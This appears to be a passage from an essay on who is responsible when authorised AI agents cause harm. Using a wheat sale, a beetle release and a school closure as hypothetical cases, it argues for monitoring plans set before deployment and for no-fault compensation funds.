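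The US government has also demanded faster disclosure. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa forms prompted the first action of a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Cross reports that the task force told AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately and called this "not optional". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But an order about unauthorised behaviour would not cover the wheat sale, the beetle release or the school closure, because the deployers had authorised all three.

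A deployer would therefore need its own plan for following up authorised acts. In the three cases it might look like this:

| Case | What to watch | Who responds | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat sale | The price during the sale, and yearly bankruptcies among importers | The fund for the price, a regulator for bankruptcies | Pause the sale, or change the trading rules |
| Beetle release | Traps around the valleys, and counts of native insects | The agency | Stop releases, trap strays and warn growers |
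| School closure | Weekly infections, including in care homes | The ministry | Reopen or close schools, and test staff |

Unlike any single fund, a regulator with the logs of many funds could see whether trading agents as a group were making bankruptcies more common.

### What a duty of response leaves out

*Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that responsibility remains even when nobody could have foreseen an outcome. Drawing on the business ethicist Daryl Koehn, it holds that a company should be judged less harshly on moral grounds in such cases, but still has a duty to put things right quickly, communicate openly, compensate fairly and make changes that prevent a recurrence.

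This argument is persuasive in the beetle case, because the agency could have warned growers as soon as its traps caught the first strays. It also fits the health ministry, which should respond to an outbreak in a care home whether or not its school closure caused the outbreak. But the ministry's duty comes from its role in public health and would be the same if it had never used an agent. The pension fund has no such role, and if it cannot find out whom its sale ruined, it cannot respond to them.

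If a company's duty begins only when it has notice of a problem, the company also has a reason not to look for problems. The remedy is to make monitoring part of the duty, with a schedule and a budget fixed before the agent acts.

The most serious objection is that a duty to respond does little for people who have suffered irreversible harm. Once the thirty residents have died, a quick response can protect only others. If the duty consisted only of repair, the deployer would have to do the least about the worst harms, because those cannot be repaired.

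Compensation is the only part of the response that could give the families anything substantial, but it raises the problem of proof again. Shavit and colleagues want at least one human or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm by an AI agent. The word "direct" probably excludes the care home deaths, and a court would ask the families for evidence that nobody has. Their only realistic chance of payment would be from a fund that did not require them to prove the cause. The ministry would have to set up the fund before using the agent, because afterwards nobody could show that the ministry owed these families more than any others.
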